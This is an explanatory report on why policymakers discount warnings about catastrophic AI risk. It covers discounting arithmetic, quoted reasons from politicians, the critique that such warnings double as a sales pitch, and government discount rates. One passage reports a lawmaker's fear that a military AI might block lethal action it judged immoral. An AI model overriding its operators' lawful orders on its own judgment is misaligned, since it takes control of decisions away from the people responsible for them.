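# Why Policymakers Discount Warnings About Advanced AI, and Which Ways of Framing Them Work

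## What it means for a policymaker to discount a warning

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence warn governments that it could cause a catastrophe. They are mostly concerned about advanced AI, which ranges from systems as capable as today's best to systems that would outperform people at most tasks. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, including extinction.

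The best-known warning is a single sentence from May 2023, whose signatories called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They include the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of such companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing that research.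 In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic over the danger, and the company's head of alignment science put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). OpenAI's leaders had voiced similar fears days before (VandeHei and Allen, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

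Here, a policymaker is an elected politician, official or adviser who can start, shape or block a public decision. To discount a warning is to give it, for any reason, less weight than it would deserve if it were true, so a policymaker who discounts a warning may be right to do so. Policymakers often discount warnings about AI. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from an American think tank, says they are inclined to dismiss fears of extinction as "overblown and speculative", and largely agrees that other concerns should come first.

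### Four judgments

A warning changes a decision only if a policymaker notices it, believes it, ranks it above other business and acts on it. Christoph Meyer, a political scientist who has studied warnings of war from Rwanda in 1994 to Crimea in 2014, observed in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020) that many experts are satisfied to be "heard and understood" and do not press for their advice to be accepted, prioritised and acted upon. An older scheme from Michael Watkins and Max Bazerman, which West summarises in *Best In Brief*, has three steps: recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation. It has no separate step for belief, which makes it a poor fit for AI, where much of the dispute is about whether to believe the warnings.

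A hypothetical technology minister in a mid-sized country receives a four-page note from a scientist. The scientist warns her that within five years AI systems may do most AI research, and that their makers may then lose control of them. The scientist recommends that the country give its AI institute the legal power to test new systems before release.

A policymaker may never really notice a warning. Her private office may file it with forty others and draft a letter of thanks. Meyer points out that experts come across few warnings in their own reading, while decision-makers get them from all sides, usually with a request for money.

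A policymaker may also read a scientist's warning and not believe it. Politicians learn to look for the interest behind an expert's claim, and she quickly finds one here because the scientist used to work for a company that profits when people think its product is immensely powerful. After an adviser recalls an earlier forecast that came to nothing, she just sends the scientist a letter of thanks.

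Suppose instead that she believes the warning, or at least gives it a one in ten chance of being right. That same week a hospital computer system has failed, patients have missed operations, and the opposition raises the failure every day. The note goes on a list for the next session of parliament, when it will have to compete with new emergencies.

Finally, suppose the policymaker puts the warning at the top of her list and asks her officials what to do. When they answer that the developers are all abroad, that the institute has eleven staff and that the finance ministry will not pay for more, she commissions a review.

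These four outcomes are hard to tell apart from outside. In every case the scientist gets a courteous reply and the law stays the same. The scientist may well conclude that the minister did not believe the note, because disbelief is the most natural thing for a scientist to argue against. "Uptake" here means whatever a warning changes in its receiver, from attention through belief and priority to action, so it includes partial results. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, also argue for judging a warning's impact by more than whether effective prevention followed. They divide what a warning may contain into claims about knowledge, relevance and action, which correspond fairly closely to believing, ranking and acting. The 2023 sentence has a claim about relevance and almost nothing about action, while the 2026 statement has some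 of both.

A minister who sees that believing a warning would wreck her legislative programme has a motive to find it unconvincing, so what looks like disbelief can begin as a judgment about priorities. *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats* (Meyer, 2016) describes this in the months before the attacks of 11 September 2001, when a new American administration did not welcome warnings about al-Qaeda because they distracted from its foreign policy agenda.

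### Three meanings of "discounting"

People use "discount" to mean at least three things: doubting that the harm will happen, caring less about it because it comes later, and seeing nothing useful to do about it. To keep these separate, let *p* be the policymaker's estimate of the chance of harm, *w* the weight the harm keeps after any reduction for delay (1 if a later harm counts as much as a present one), and *r* the share of the risk that the proposed act would remove. The value of acting, as a fraction of the whole harm, is then *p* × *w* × *r*, which the policymaker compares with the drawbacks of acting.

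| The minister | *p* | *w* | *r* | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doubts the harm | 1% | 1 | 50% | 0.5% |
| cares less about later harms | 10% | 0.1 | 50% | 0.5% |
| doubts the remedy | 10% | 1 | 5% | 0.5% |

All three ministers in the table will make the same choice, probably to do nothing. But better evidence of danger would move them by very different amounts. If the minister who doubts the harm became certain of it, the value of acting would rise to 50%. For the minister who doubts the remedy, the same certainty would raise it only to 5%. The impatient minister is quite extreme, since discounting a harm to a tenth of its weight takes a rate of 8% a year over thirty years. Impatience is a much weaker reason to discount a warning about the next ten years.

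Only the middle row is time discounting in the strict sense, which means giving a cost or benefit less weight because it comes later. Economists sometimes use the term, confusingly, for any reason to care less about a later outcome, including uncertainty. In practice, delay also adds uncertainty, since a promise for 2060 is less certain than one for 2030. Standard survey measures of patience tend to mix delay with uncertainty, according to *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys*.

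When researchers separate impatience from uncertainty, impatience seems to matter less than is often assumed. *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) reports an experiment in which Americans were told about a reform of Social Security, the public pension system, with benefits arriving after different delays. Support fell as the delay grew, but there was little sign of impatience as such. Much of the fall came from uncertainty about how policies work out over the long run and about whether politicians would keep to them, which is a doubt about the remedy. *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2017) tied support for such investments to the institutions that would carry them out. These findings are about citizens, and ministers may differ, if only because they have some say in whether the promise is kept.

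### When discounting is a mistake

A policymaker who gives a warning little weight makes an error only if the evidence available at the time justified giving it more. The Brookings commentary is a fair test. It gave reasons for attending first to more urgent problems, which would include everyday harms that people already face or expect soon, such as lost jobs or injury to children. It argued that gains from training ever larger models were slowing, and cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It also said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research at the level of an ordinary human technician.

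A minister who read that in July 2025 and put AI catastrophe low on her list was reasoning, whatever one thinks of the premises. A year later the premises had gone. AI systems were making new mathematics and speeding up research, and the chief scientists of several developers were signing a public statement about the automation of their own field. A minister who keeps the old ranking for the old reasons is now making a mistake, though nothing in her behaviour has changed. (She could still have other reasons. Doubt about the remedy does not depend on how capable the systems are.)

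Policymakers can err by ignoring a true warning or by acting on a false one. Meyer's 2016 paper gives three cases of each. Its examples of doing too little, too late are the September 11 attacks in 2001, the 2008 financial crisis and Russia's aggression against Ukraine in 2014. Its examples of doing too much, too soon are the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the response to swine flu in 2009 and the closure of northern European airspace in 2010 after an Icelandic volcano erupted. The closure shows how expensive caution can be. Aviation authorities applied a rule that aircraft should avoid ash in any concentration, and daily flights fell by more than 80% within three days. The disruption affected 10 million passengers and cost the industry over $1.7 billion before the authorities replaced the blanket ban with graded zones.

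Meyer notes that nobody knows whether governments more often underreact or overreact to warnings, but scholars have mostly studied underreaction. He worries about the resulting advice, because if every inquiry recommends more warnings and quicker responses, governments will end up with more warnings than they can act on. Each mistake can also lead to the other. In early 2020, many British officials still remembered being accused of overreacting to swine flu.

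Hindsight makes both mistakes look more obvious than they were. Writers on the Rwandan genocide often cite plentiful early warnings, but on closer reading many of these were too vague or too weakly supported to count as warnings. A warning also counts as a false alarm if no harm follows, even if it was reasonable when given. If ten warnings each correctly give a 10% chance of disaster, about nine will be false alarms. A policymaker who judges warners only by outcomes will therefore learn to ignore well-calibrated ones.

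### Words for how a warning comes across

Framing means presenting the same risk through different harms, time spans, stories or comparisons. The scientist's note could describe the same loss of control in two versions, one opening with human extinction and the other with an AI system that breaks into hospital networks. If the facts or probabilities also change, the versions are different warnings, and an experiment comparing them no longer tests framing alone.

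Psychological distance is how far off something feels in time, space, or likelihood, or from oneself and people like oneself. It can differ from actual distance, so a danger five years away can feel more remote than a pension shortfall twenty years away. Construal level theory holds that people think more abstractly about whatever feels remote.

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important. It can change while people's beliefs stay the same. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the days after the September resignation. By itself, that surge is evidence that people noticed the issue and perhaps that they ranked it higher. Public salience is also distinct from a minister's own priorities, though one can influence the other.

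### Which evidence counts for most

Field experiments on legislators are the first evidence to consult on whether a message would change what a policymaker does. Researchers randomly assign real officials to receive different versions of a message, then record what they do. The experiments observe the relevant people in their ordinary work, and random assignment means that a difference in response comes from the message. Their weakness is that researchers can observe only some of what officials do. *How Responsive are Political Elites?* (Costa, 2017) pooled the experiments on how officials respond to messages from constituents, but an office can reply to an email without the official changing a vote or a budget line.

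Surveys of politicians can ask policymakers directly about their beliefs and priorities, and some include randomised experiments. But politicians don't have to act on their answers, and those who respond may not be typical. *Politicians’ Theories of Voting Behavior*, which draws on interviews with nearly a thousand politicians in 11 countries, had a response rate of 85% in Belgium and 12% in Canada, so Belgians made up 23% of the sample.

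Experiments on the public are far more common than experiments on policymakers, because members of the public are cheap to recruit. These experiments can isolate one feature of a message very precisely. In *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, Barnfield (2024) had 2,405 people in Britain choose between invented life-saving policies. Because the policies differed at random in cost, delay and number of lives saved, the study could show that delay mattered less to participants than the number of lives saved. Such a result does not directly show how a minister would decide.

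One problem with applying experiments on the public to policymakers is that the two groups may respond differently. Joshua Kertzer collected experiments that researchers had run in the same form on ordinary citizens and on elites, who included current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers. The effect on elites differed significantly from the effect on citizens in only 19 of 162 comparisons. But the two groups would also look alike if the treatments affected neither. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) re-examined the analysis in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, and warn that a confident conclusion may have to wait for more experiments with real effects. The similarity is a reason to take public experiments seriously, but only as a first guess about policymakers.

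People also respond differently in surveys than in real life. PoliSciData's *Survey vs Field* summarises a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, on how voters treat corrupt politicians. News of corruption reduced support for a politician by about 32 percentage points in survey experiments but had almost no effect in field experiments. A message about AI that works in a survey, where no other news competes for attention, could lose just as much of its effect outside one.

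Focus groups, which are small moderated discussions, provide weaker evidence of effect than any of these. They are useful for finding out what people take a phrase to mean and which objection they raise first. They cannot show how common a view is or what caused it, because each group has only about a dozen people, who can influence one another's answers.

Case histories are the weakest kind of evidence for proving causes, but the only kind that follows a real warning through all four judgments. They are also prone to selection bias. Meyer chose his six cases partly because the news media had treated them as possible fiascos, and he openly defends starting with the visible ones. A warning that worked rarely attracts an inquiry, because no disaster followed. Several case histories that agree are good evidence, but a single vivid case, often the one everybody remembers, is much weaker evidence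 than it seems.

Many of the experiments give their results as a standardised effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average. Suppose officials rate their concern about AI from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2.5. If those who got a briefing average 5.5 and the rest average 5.0, *d* is 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With a *d* of 0.2, a randomly chosen official from the briefed group would show more concern than one from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and about 71% with a *d* of 0.8.

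The size of *d* does not show how important an effect is. A large effect on stated concern may not change any votes, and a small one may matter if the decision is close. A study that finds no significant effect also does not show that there is none, particularly if it studies politicians, because there are so few of them to recruit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true *d* of 0.2, researchers need about 390 people in each of two groups, and the British House of Commons has only 650 members.

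## Finding out whether the doubt is about the risk, the messenger or the remedy

Anyone warning a policymaker about advanced AI needs to find out what that policymaker doubts before choosing a framing. If a scientist's note gets only a letter of thanks because the minister suspects a sales pitch, a more alarming note will sound like more of the same pitch.

### The reasons policymakers give

After the Anthropic researchers' warnings in September 2026, reporters asked American politicians and officials to respond. Their answers included a useful range of reasons for holding back.

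One doubt was that the people giving the warnings had gone too far to be credible. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes the senior Democrat on a congressional committee, who spoke anonymously about Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned. "I think he's wrong," the lawmaker said, adding that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a proposed select committee on AI, because it would be "a waste" to have staff learn the subject when a special panel could do the work. Other members privately disliked the proposal because the new panel might take business from existing committees.

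Several Republican senators pointed to what the companies stood to gain. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, saw "rent-seeking by giant companies", meaning an attempt to profit from favourable rules instead of better products. Rick Scott said that when he was a governor, businesses that asked for regulation wanted less competition. Both remarks come from *'I'm not buying it': Republicans scoff at apocalyptic AI warnings* (2026), a report by the partisan outlet Raw Story based on first-hand interviews. Stan (2026) reported in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* that Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of an "alarmist approach" ahead of the company's sale of shares to the public.

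Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, called the fears overstated. He said that companies could slow down if they wanted to, but a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also quotes John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, who saw no solution ready for a vote and mentioned the tight timetable and other legislation.

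Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, spoke of a "doom loop" and a "fear of change". He thought the free market, along with cooperation between companies and with government, could deal with the harms. Michael had helped lead failed negotiations with Anthropic over military use of its systems, according to *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time.

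These politicians may not have given reporters their real reasons. They spoke shortly before an election, and most of the Republicans spoke after President Trump had called the danger a "hoax". The anonymous Democrat may have been the most candid, though this can't be verified.

### Pulling the reasons apart

Someone warning about AI could easily misread Cruz's remarks, for example, as doubt about the risk. He mocked the companies' motives, but BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reports that earlier that month he had pointed on television to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks". Answering him with more evidence of danger would have meant arguing a point he had partly granted.

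The argument about China also rests on more than one doubt. Johnson used it against a moratorium. Senator Ted Budd likewise told Raw Story that there was no need to slow down because China was not slowing down, but he wanted the companies to focus their engineers on safety. A rival that carries on lowers *r*, the share of the risk that a national pause would remove, and increases the disadvantages of pausing. It does much less to weaken the case for testing systems at home before release. The argument also depends partly on doubt about the risk itself, because building the next system first would hardly be an advantage if it escaped its makers' control.

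A warner can separate the doubts by asking the policymaker to suppose one thing at a time.

- "If you were certain of the danger, what would you do about it?" A minister who would still do nothing has a doubt about the remedy, or about her power to carry it out.
- "Would it matter if your own security service had told you this?" If it would, the doubt is at least partly about the messenger.
- "What would you need to see to think this twice as likely?" Someone who can name an observation has a doubt that evidence could move. Someone who can't may be objecting to something else.
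- "Whose job would this be?" The answer may be another department, in which case the warning has gone to the wrong desk.

These questions follow from the arithmetic of *p*, *w* and *r* and are not a validated interview method. A polite minister can give misleading answers to all of them, though her adviser may be more candid.

It also helps to ask which danger the policymaker has in mind. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes an April 2026 roundtable where House subcommittee members from both parties shared their fears. One worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, another about pornographic images in a real person's likeness. A third feared that a military AI might block lethal action because it judged the action immoral. Many in the room would have seemed to agree with a scientist warning about loss of control,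 but the third member might well have wanted a weapon that obeys orders more reliably.

In 2019, the sponsor of an Idaho bill on software that assesses defendants before trial changed the bill to meet objections. Its supporters had warned about racial bias and wanted proof that the software was free of it. One opponent denied that such bias existed, and a representative of defence lawyers called it "a theoretical potential problem" compared with the real unfairness of the bail system. The sponsor then dropped the demand for proof and argued only that the public should be able to see how the software worked. The amended bill passed unanimously, according to Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, but it lacked the protection its supporters had originally sought. Anyone who changes a remedy to meet an objection has to check that the new version still removes a worthwhile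 share of the risk.

### What surveys of officials add

Senators who talk to reporters in corridors are not typical policymakers. Surveys reach quieter ones, although the two described here are by now history.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports on surveys that asked local elected officials the same questions before and after the release of ChatGPT. CivicPulse, a non-profit that surveys officials for researchers, drew random samples of officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. It obtained 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023.

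Just over half of the officials (52% in the paper's summary, 54% in its results) did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, while 30% did. And 57% thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make such decisions in the next few years. An official who feels uninformed and doesn't expect to make decisions about AI soon has little reason to study a warning, whatever she thinks of the danger.

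Between the waves, the share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. The study cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT, the obvious explanation, from everything else that happened that year.

The most useful finding for diagnosis is that Democrats and Republicans held similar views on most of the risks and benefits but differed much more over what government should do. Jacobson and colleagues found something similar when they surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. When asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than easy enough to address. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, and Republicans were about 31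 percentage points less supportive of building up the government's capacity and expertise in AI.

So the first guess about a reluctant Republican legislator of that period should have been that they doubted the remedy. That guess is weak, because only 129 of the 7,355 legislators invited took part in the survey, and those who did may well care more about AI than their colleagues. The bills before state legislatures then dealt with hiring software and facial recognition, which are very different from systems that might escape control. A national minister in 2026 could differ from these legislators in almost every respect.

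### Why it is hard to make policy from the end of the world

Jack Clark's *Import AI 410* (2025) is the best-known account of the problem from the policymaker's point of view. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is one of the people giving the warnings. He describes the motives of many people who go into AI policy as literally "eschatological", meaning that they concern the end of the world.

Clark asks readers to imagine a senior policymaker's morning. Over breakfast she thinks about a land war in Europe and the risk of inflation. On the way to work she worries about a collision between the United States and China, then reads a classified briefing on seventeen groups that are planning attacks. Next, an earnest young person with a PhD tells her that something like a god will arrive in two years and that everyone will die unless she deals with it now. Clark argues that people with such views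 often fail to notice how mad they sound and have too little sympathy for the people they are talking to.

Suppose she acts anyway. Her government cannot easily control most of the companies or their infrastructure, and the experts she consults think each other badly wrong. If she succeeds, she will have averted or delayed a catastrophe that most people had never heard of and only a minority of the rest expected. She cannot tell whether her policies worked. When she goes back to the young expert for reassurance, the expert thanks her for doing the bare minimum and says the danger has grown since they last spoke.

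On this account, a sensible, far-sighted policymaker could believe the whole warning and still face a job in which nobody can show that she succeeded. Flood defences also prevent disasters that nobody sees, but engineers can inspect a wall and, every few years, see whether it holds back high water.

Clark's morning is imagined, with no data behind it, and part of it is out of date. The warnings sound less mad than they did in April 2025. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said "the threats are real" in an interview with Kight (2026), *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers said they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). The part about remedies has held up better. Thune was working on a bill with a Democratic colleague, but told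 reporters he did not know whether it would get traction. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, found no agreement in Congress on what to do.

### The case that policymakers are right to discount

Forecasts about AI have often been wrong. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within about five years. Five years later, hospitals were still short of radiologists. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. A policymaker who remembers these episodes can discount the next forecast without understanding neural networks.

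She can also ask who benefits from the warning. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that extinction warnings can double as a pitch for the technology's extraordinary power. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes a more detailed charge in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that investigates automated decision-making. The article compares the AI industry's strategy with that of the tobacco industry. In December 1953 the heads of several cigarette companies met in New York and decided to answer the science on smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives found a better method, because talking about a future catastrophe makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the makers of the technology can handle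 the danger.

Kayser-Bril supports this mainly with the events of 2023. That March, Elon Musk and some other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed one. Politicians were then negotiating the European Union's AI Act, which the companies saw as a threat to their profits. In September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the one-sentence extinction statement, and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril thinks it unlikely that the executives secretly agreed on this, and more likely that each noticed that the story worked.

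Finally, the people warning about AI disagree about how a disaster would happen. One expert may tell a minister about a system that seizes power, another about an engineered virus, and a third about people handing over one decision after another until none are left. These scenarios call for different laws. Dario Amodei concedes that in the years before AI's large effects were visible, the right policies would have been difficult to design even with the political will, because nobody knew exactly what shape those effects would take.

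### What the warners can answer

The bad forecasts justify starting with low confidence in any new one, but not refusing to revise that estimate. Sceptics have been wrong too, and some of the Brookings commentary's reasons for calm stopped being true after about a year. Simon and Hinton were wrong mainly about dates, which is a reason to distrust a warner's timetable more than the warning itself.

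The charges of self-interest do not fit together very well. Cruz thinks the companies want to be regulated, and Kayser-Bril thinks they want to avoid regulation. Both could be right if a company wanted weak rules that burden its rivals, but then one would expect the leading companies to ask for similar rules. Yet Gold and Wu report that in September 2026 OpenAI supported Senate talks that Anthropic was sceptical of. The evidence from 2023 is also weaker than it looks. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic never signed the call for a moratorium, and a company willing to stop if everyone stopped would still gain little by stopping alone. Musk is a harder case, since he founded a new AI company that same year. If the warnings were meant to weaken the AI Act, they partly backfired, because the final law put extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

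People who dismiss warnings can have interests too. Michael was in a legal fight with the company whose researchers he was rebutting, and his job was to speed up the military's adoption of AI.

A company's interest in giving a warning makes the warning weaker evidence. Its strength depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to give it if the danger were real than if it were not. Suppose a minister starts out thinking there is a 2% chance of catastrophe. If she believes a chief executive would talk about extinction just as readily either way, his speech gives her no evidence, and she should stay at 2%. If she also believes an employee is eight times as likely to resign in protest and forfeit money if the danger is real, one such resignation should move her odds from 2 to 98 up to 16 to 98, a probability of about 14%.

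That is why it matters that some insiders have given up money to speak. Solender reports that Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic when he left, which makes his warning hard to dismiss as a sales pitch. Coxon also stopped building the technology, which answers Senator Scott, who told Raw Story that nobody with a family should be building something that would kill them.

The factor of eight is invented, and there are reasons to set it lower. Giving up money is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people are often wrong, and a company known for worrying about AI will attract employees who already worry. Coxon had also been there for only four months, so he may have given up less than a longer-serving colleague would. The former colleagues who publicly agreed with him were not independent witnesses, since they had worked in the same place and heard the same arguments. A policymaker could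 reasonably accept that Coxon was sincere and still want to hear from someone who had never worked at an AI company.

Disagreement about how AI would cause harm matters more for some remedies than for others. A hospital can prepare for mass casualties without knowing whether they will come from a train crash or a fire. Similarly, requiring developers to test their systems and report accidents makes sense under most of the scenarios worried experts describe. Banning one particular kind of system requires much firmer agreement about what that system would do.

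### Choosing who delivers the warning

The state legislators whom Jacobson and colleagues surveyed also ranked how important it was to listen to seven kinds of source on AI, including companies, academics, the media and international bodies. Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. On AI policy in general, Democrats ranked academics second on average and Republicans ranked them third. On narrower questions, the parties agreed about academics, ranking them second on ethical and social issues and third on security and economic competitiveness.

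Two bills in Colorado fit this pattern. In 2021 the legislature debated the use of AI in insurance pricing. Industry groups testified on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other, no academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. A year later six academics testified in favour of limits on facial recognition, and that bill won more Republican support. But the difference in support may have had other causes. The earlier debate centred on racial discrimination, which already divided the parties, and the later bill restricted police and schools instead of private insurers.

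As a first guess, an academic without company funding therefore seems the safest messenger for a mixed audience. The finding that Republicans respect companies needs more caution in 2026, because the question was about private companies in general, and a legislator may trust local employers while thinking that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to write their own rules. The messenger also has to suit the individual. In Michael's office, a good argument would probably be less persuasive coming from an Anthropic employee.

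Some policymakers tolerate blunt talk better than the anonymous Democrat did. The campaign group ControlAI tells legislators about the risk of extinction "without mincing words". Its *2025 Impact report* states that it briefed over 200 parliamentarians in little more than a year, and that more than 110 British lawmakers now recognise superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as a threat to national security. These self-reported figures are decent evidence that extreme claims do not always end the conversation. But they leave out how many listeners the briefings put off, and legislators who agree to a meeting may be unusually receptive.

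When a policymaker objects that experts disagree, the person warning her will want to show that they agree. Climate researchers have thoroughly tested messages about expert agreement, though mostly on the public. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), Većkalov and colleagues told participants how many climate scientists accept that humans are causing climate change. The message corrected people's estimates of scientific agreement (*d* = 0.47), but it barely raised their worry (*d* = 0.05) and did not directly raise their support for public action. Correcting a minister's view of expert opinion may likewise not change her priorities.

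Experts also agree less about AI. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the September warnings split scientists as well as politicians, so a minister who is told that all the experts expect disaster can quickly find one who doesn't. Saying that most experts think AI could go very badly and want precautions is less dramatic than predicting extinction, but much harder to refute. In their review of earlier surveys, Hatz and colleagues report that AI researchers give non-negligible probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and that experts broadly support regulation and safety measures.

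The table matches some common signs to the doubt each most often suggests. These matches are only starting guesses, to check with the questions above.

| What the policymaker says or does | Likely doubt | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Brings up a forecast that failed | The risk | Admit the failure, then show what has changed and what would prove the new forecast wrong |
| Asks who funds you, or what the company gains | The messenger | State your interests first, and bring someone who has none |
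| Says that the experts disagree | The risk | Claim only what most of them accept |
| Says that China will not stop | The remedy, sometimes the risk | Ask which measure she means, and offer one that is useful even if China carries on |
| Says that another committee handles it | Whose job it is | Ask for an introduction to that committee |
| Says that her staff have no time | Priority | Ask for one small decision, and do the preparatory work for her |
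| Agrees warmly and asks nothing | Unclear | Ask what she would do if she were certain |

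## Working out how much delay lowers a warning's weight

People often blame impatience when a government neglects a distant danger, and some of that impatience is built into official policy. Government economists discount future costs and benefits at a published rate, so anyone can calculate how much weight a harm would lose through delay alone. A harm 40 years away loses a great deal of its weight, but one three or five years away, which is what many warnings about advanced AI now describe, loses rather little.

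### Turning a later loss into a present one

Economists compare sums from different years by converting them to present values. The present value (PV) of a later loss is the loss today that they would treat as equally bad:

PV = *X* / (1 + *s*)ᵗ

*X* is the loss, *t* is the number of years until it happens, and *s* is the social discount rate, the yearly rate at which a government discounts the future. (Economists usually write *r* for this rate, but here *r* is the share of a risk that a remedy would remove.) The weight *w* in the formula *p* × *w* × *r* is 1 / (1 + *s*)ᵗ.

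At a discount rate of 7%, a loss of $1,000 billion counts as about $935 billion if it is one year away. Each further year divides the figure by 1.07, so at 40 years only about $67 billion is left. The table gives present values in billions of dollars, adjusted for inflation.

| Rate | 3 years away | 5 years away | 10 years away | 40 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 816 | 713 | 508 | 67 |
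| 3% | 915 | 863 | 744 | 307 |
| 2% | 942 | 906 | 820 | 453 |
| 1.5% | 956 | 928 | 862 | 551 |

The choice of rate changes the answer by less than a fifth in the first column, but in the last column the highest figure is about eight times the lowest.

### Where the rate comes from

The usual starting point is the Ramsey rule, which takes its name from the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

*s* = *δ* + *μg*

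*δ* (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, the discount applied to a benefit only because it comes later. *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, and *μ* (mu) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If *μ* is 1.25, an extra pound does about 2.4 times as much good for someone with half the income. The product *μg* is the discount for wealth, since an extra pound will do less for our successors than for us if they are richer.

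Britain's Treasury used to add a third term, *L*, for catastrophic risk. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), which the Treasury commissioned from two economists, sets out the old calculation. Pure time preference was 0.5%, *μ* was 1, growth was 2% and *L* was 1%, which gave a discount rate of 3.5%.

The review proposed lowering growth to 1.5%, because the old figure was an average for 1949 to 1999, and raising *μ* to 1.25. It then subtracted half a percentage point for the chance of a rare economic disaster, since people who fear a slump value savings more. This gave 0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.875%. Freeman and Groom treated this as a rough estimate and settled on 2% after comparing it with the returns on inflation-linked government bonds, a survey and other countries' guidance. They then added one percentage point for risk, bringing the rate to 3%, because the typical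 public project pays off best when the economy is doing well and people need the money least.

The wealth markdown fits badly with a warning of catastrophe, because it assumes that later people will be richer, when after a catastrophe they may be much poorer, or dead. Freeman and Groom deal with part of this problem by proposing a lower rate of 1.5% for what they call social insurance, or measures that help most when society is in serious trouble. Their examples include preparing for pandemics and preventing the largest terrorist attacks. They don't mention AI, but a testing regime that stopped the release of a dangerous system would have the same pattern of benefits, small in most years and very large in a terrible one.

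According to the review, the old *L* combined existential risk, the risk of individual death and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, without specifying how much each contributed. Discounting for existential risk is reasonable for a railway, which has no value if nobody survives to use it. But it is the wrong way to value a measure meant to prevent the catastrophe, because a greater danger raises the discount rate and makes the measure look less valuable. Freeman and Groom kept the 1% for ordinary projects but justified it instead as an allowance for economic risk.

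### The rates governments use now

Britain has just lowered its discount rate from 3.5% to 3%. Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026) reported in September that the Treasury would make the cut to give projects with slow benefits a "fairer hearing". The Chancellor confirmed it in the Budget, and ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. The cut does not settle whether the 1.5% rate is available, so anyone who wants to argue for that rate should check the current guidance. Under the earlier rules, HM Treasury let the rate fall to 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. The review proposed a similar decline, to 2.5% after year 30 and 2.25% after year 75.

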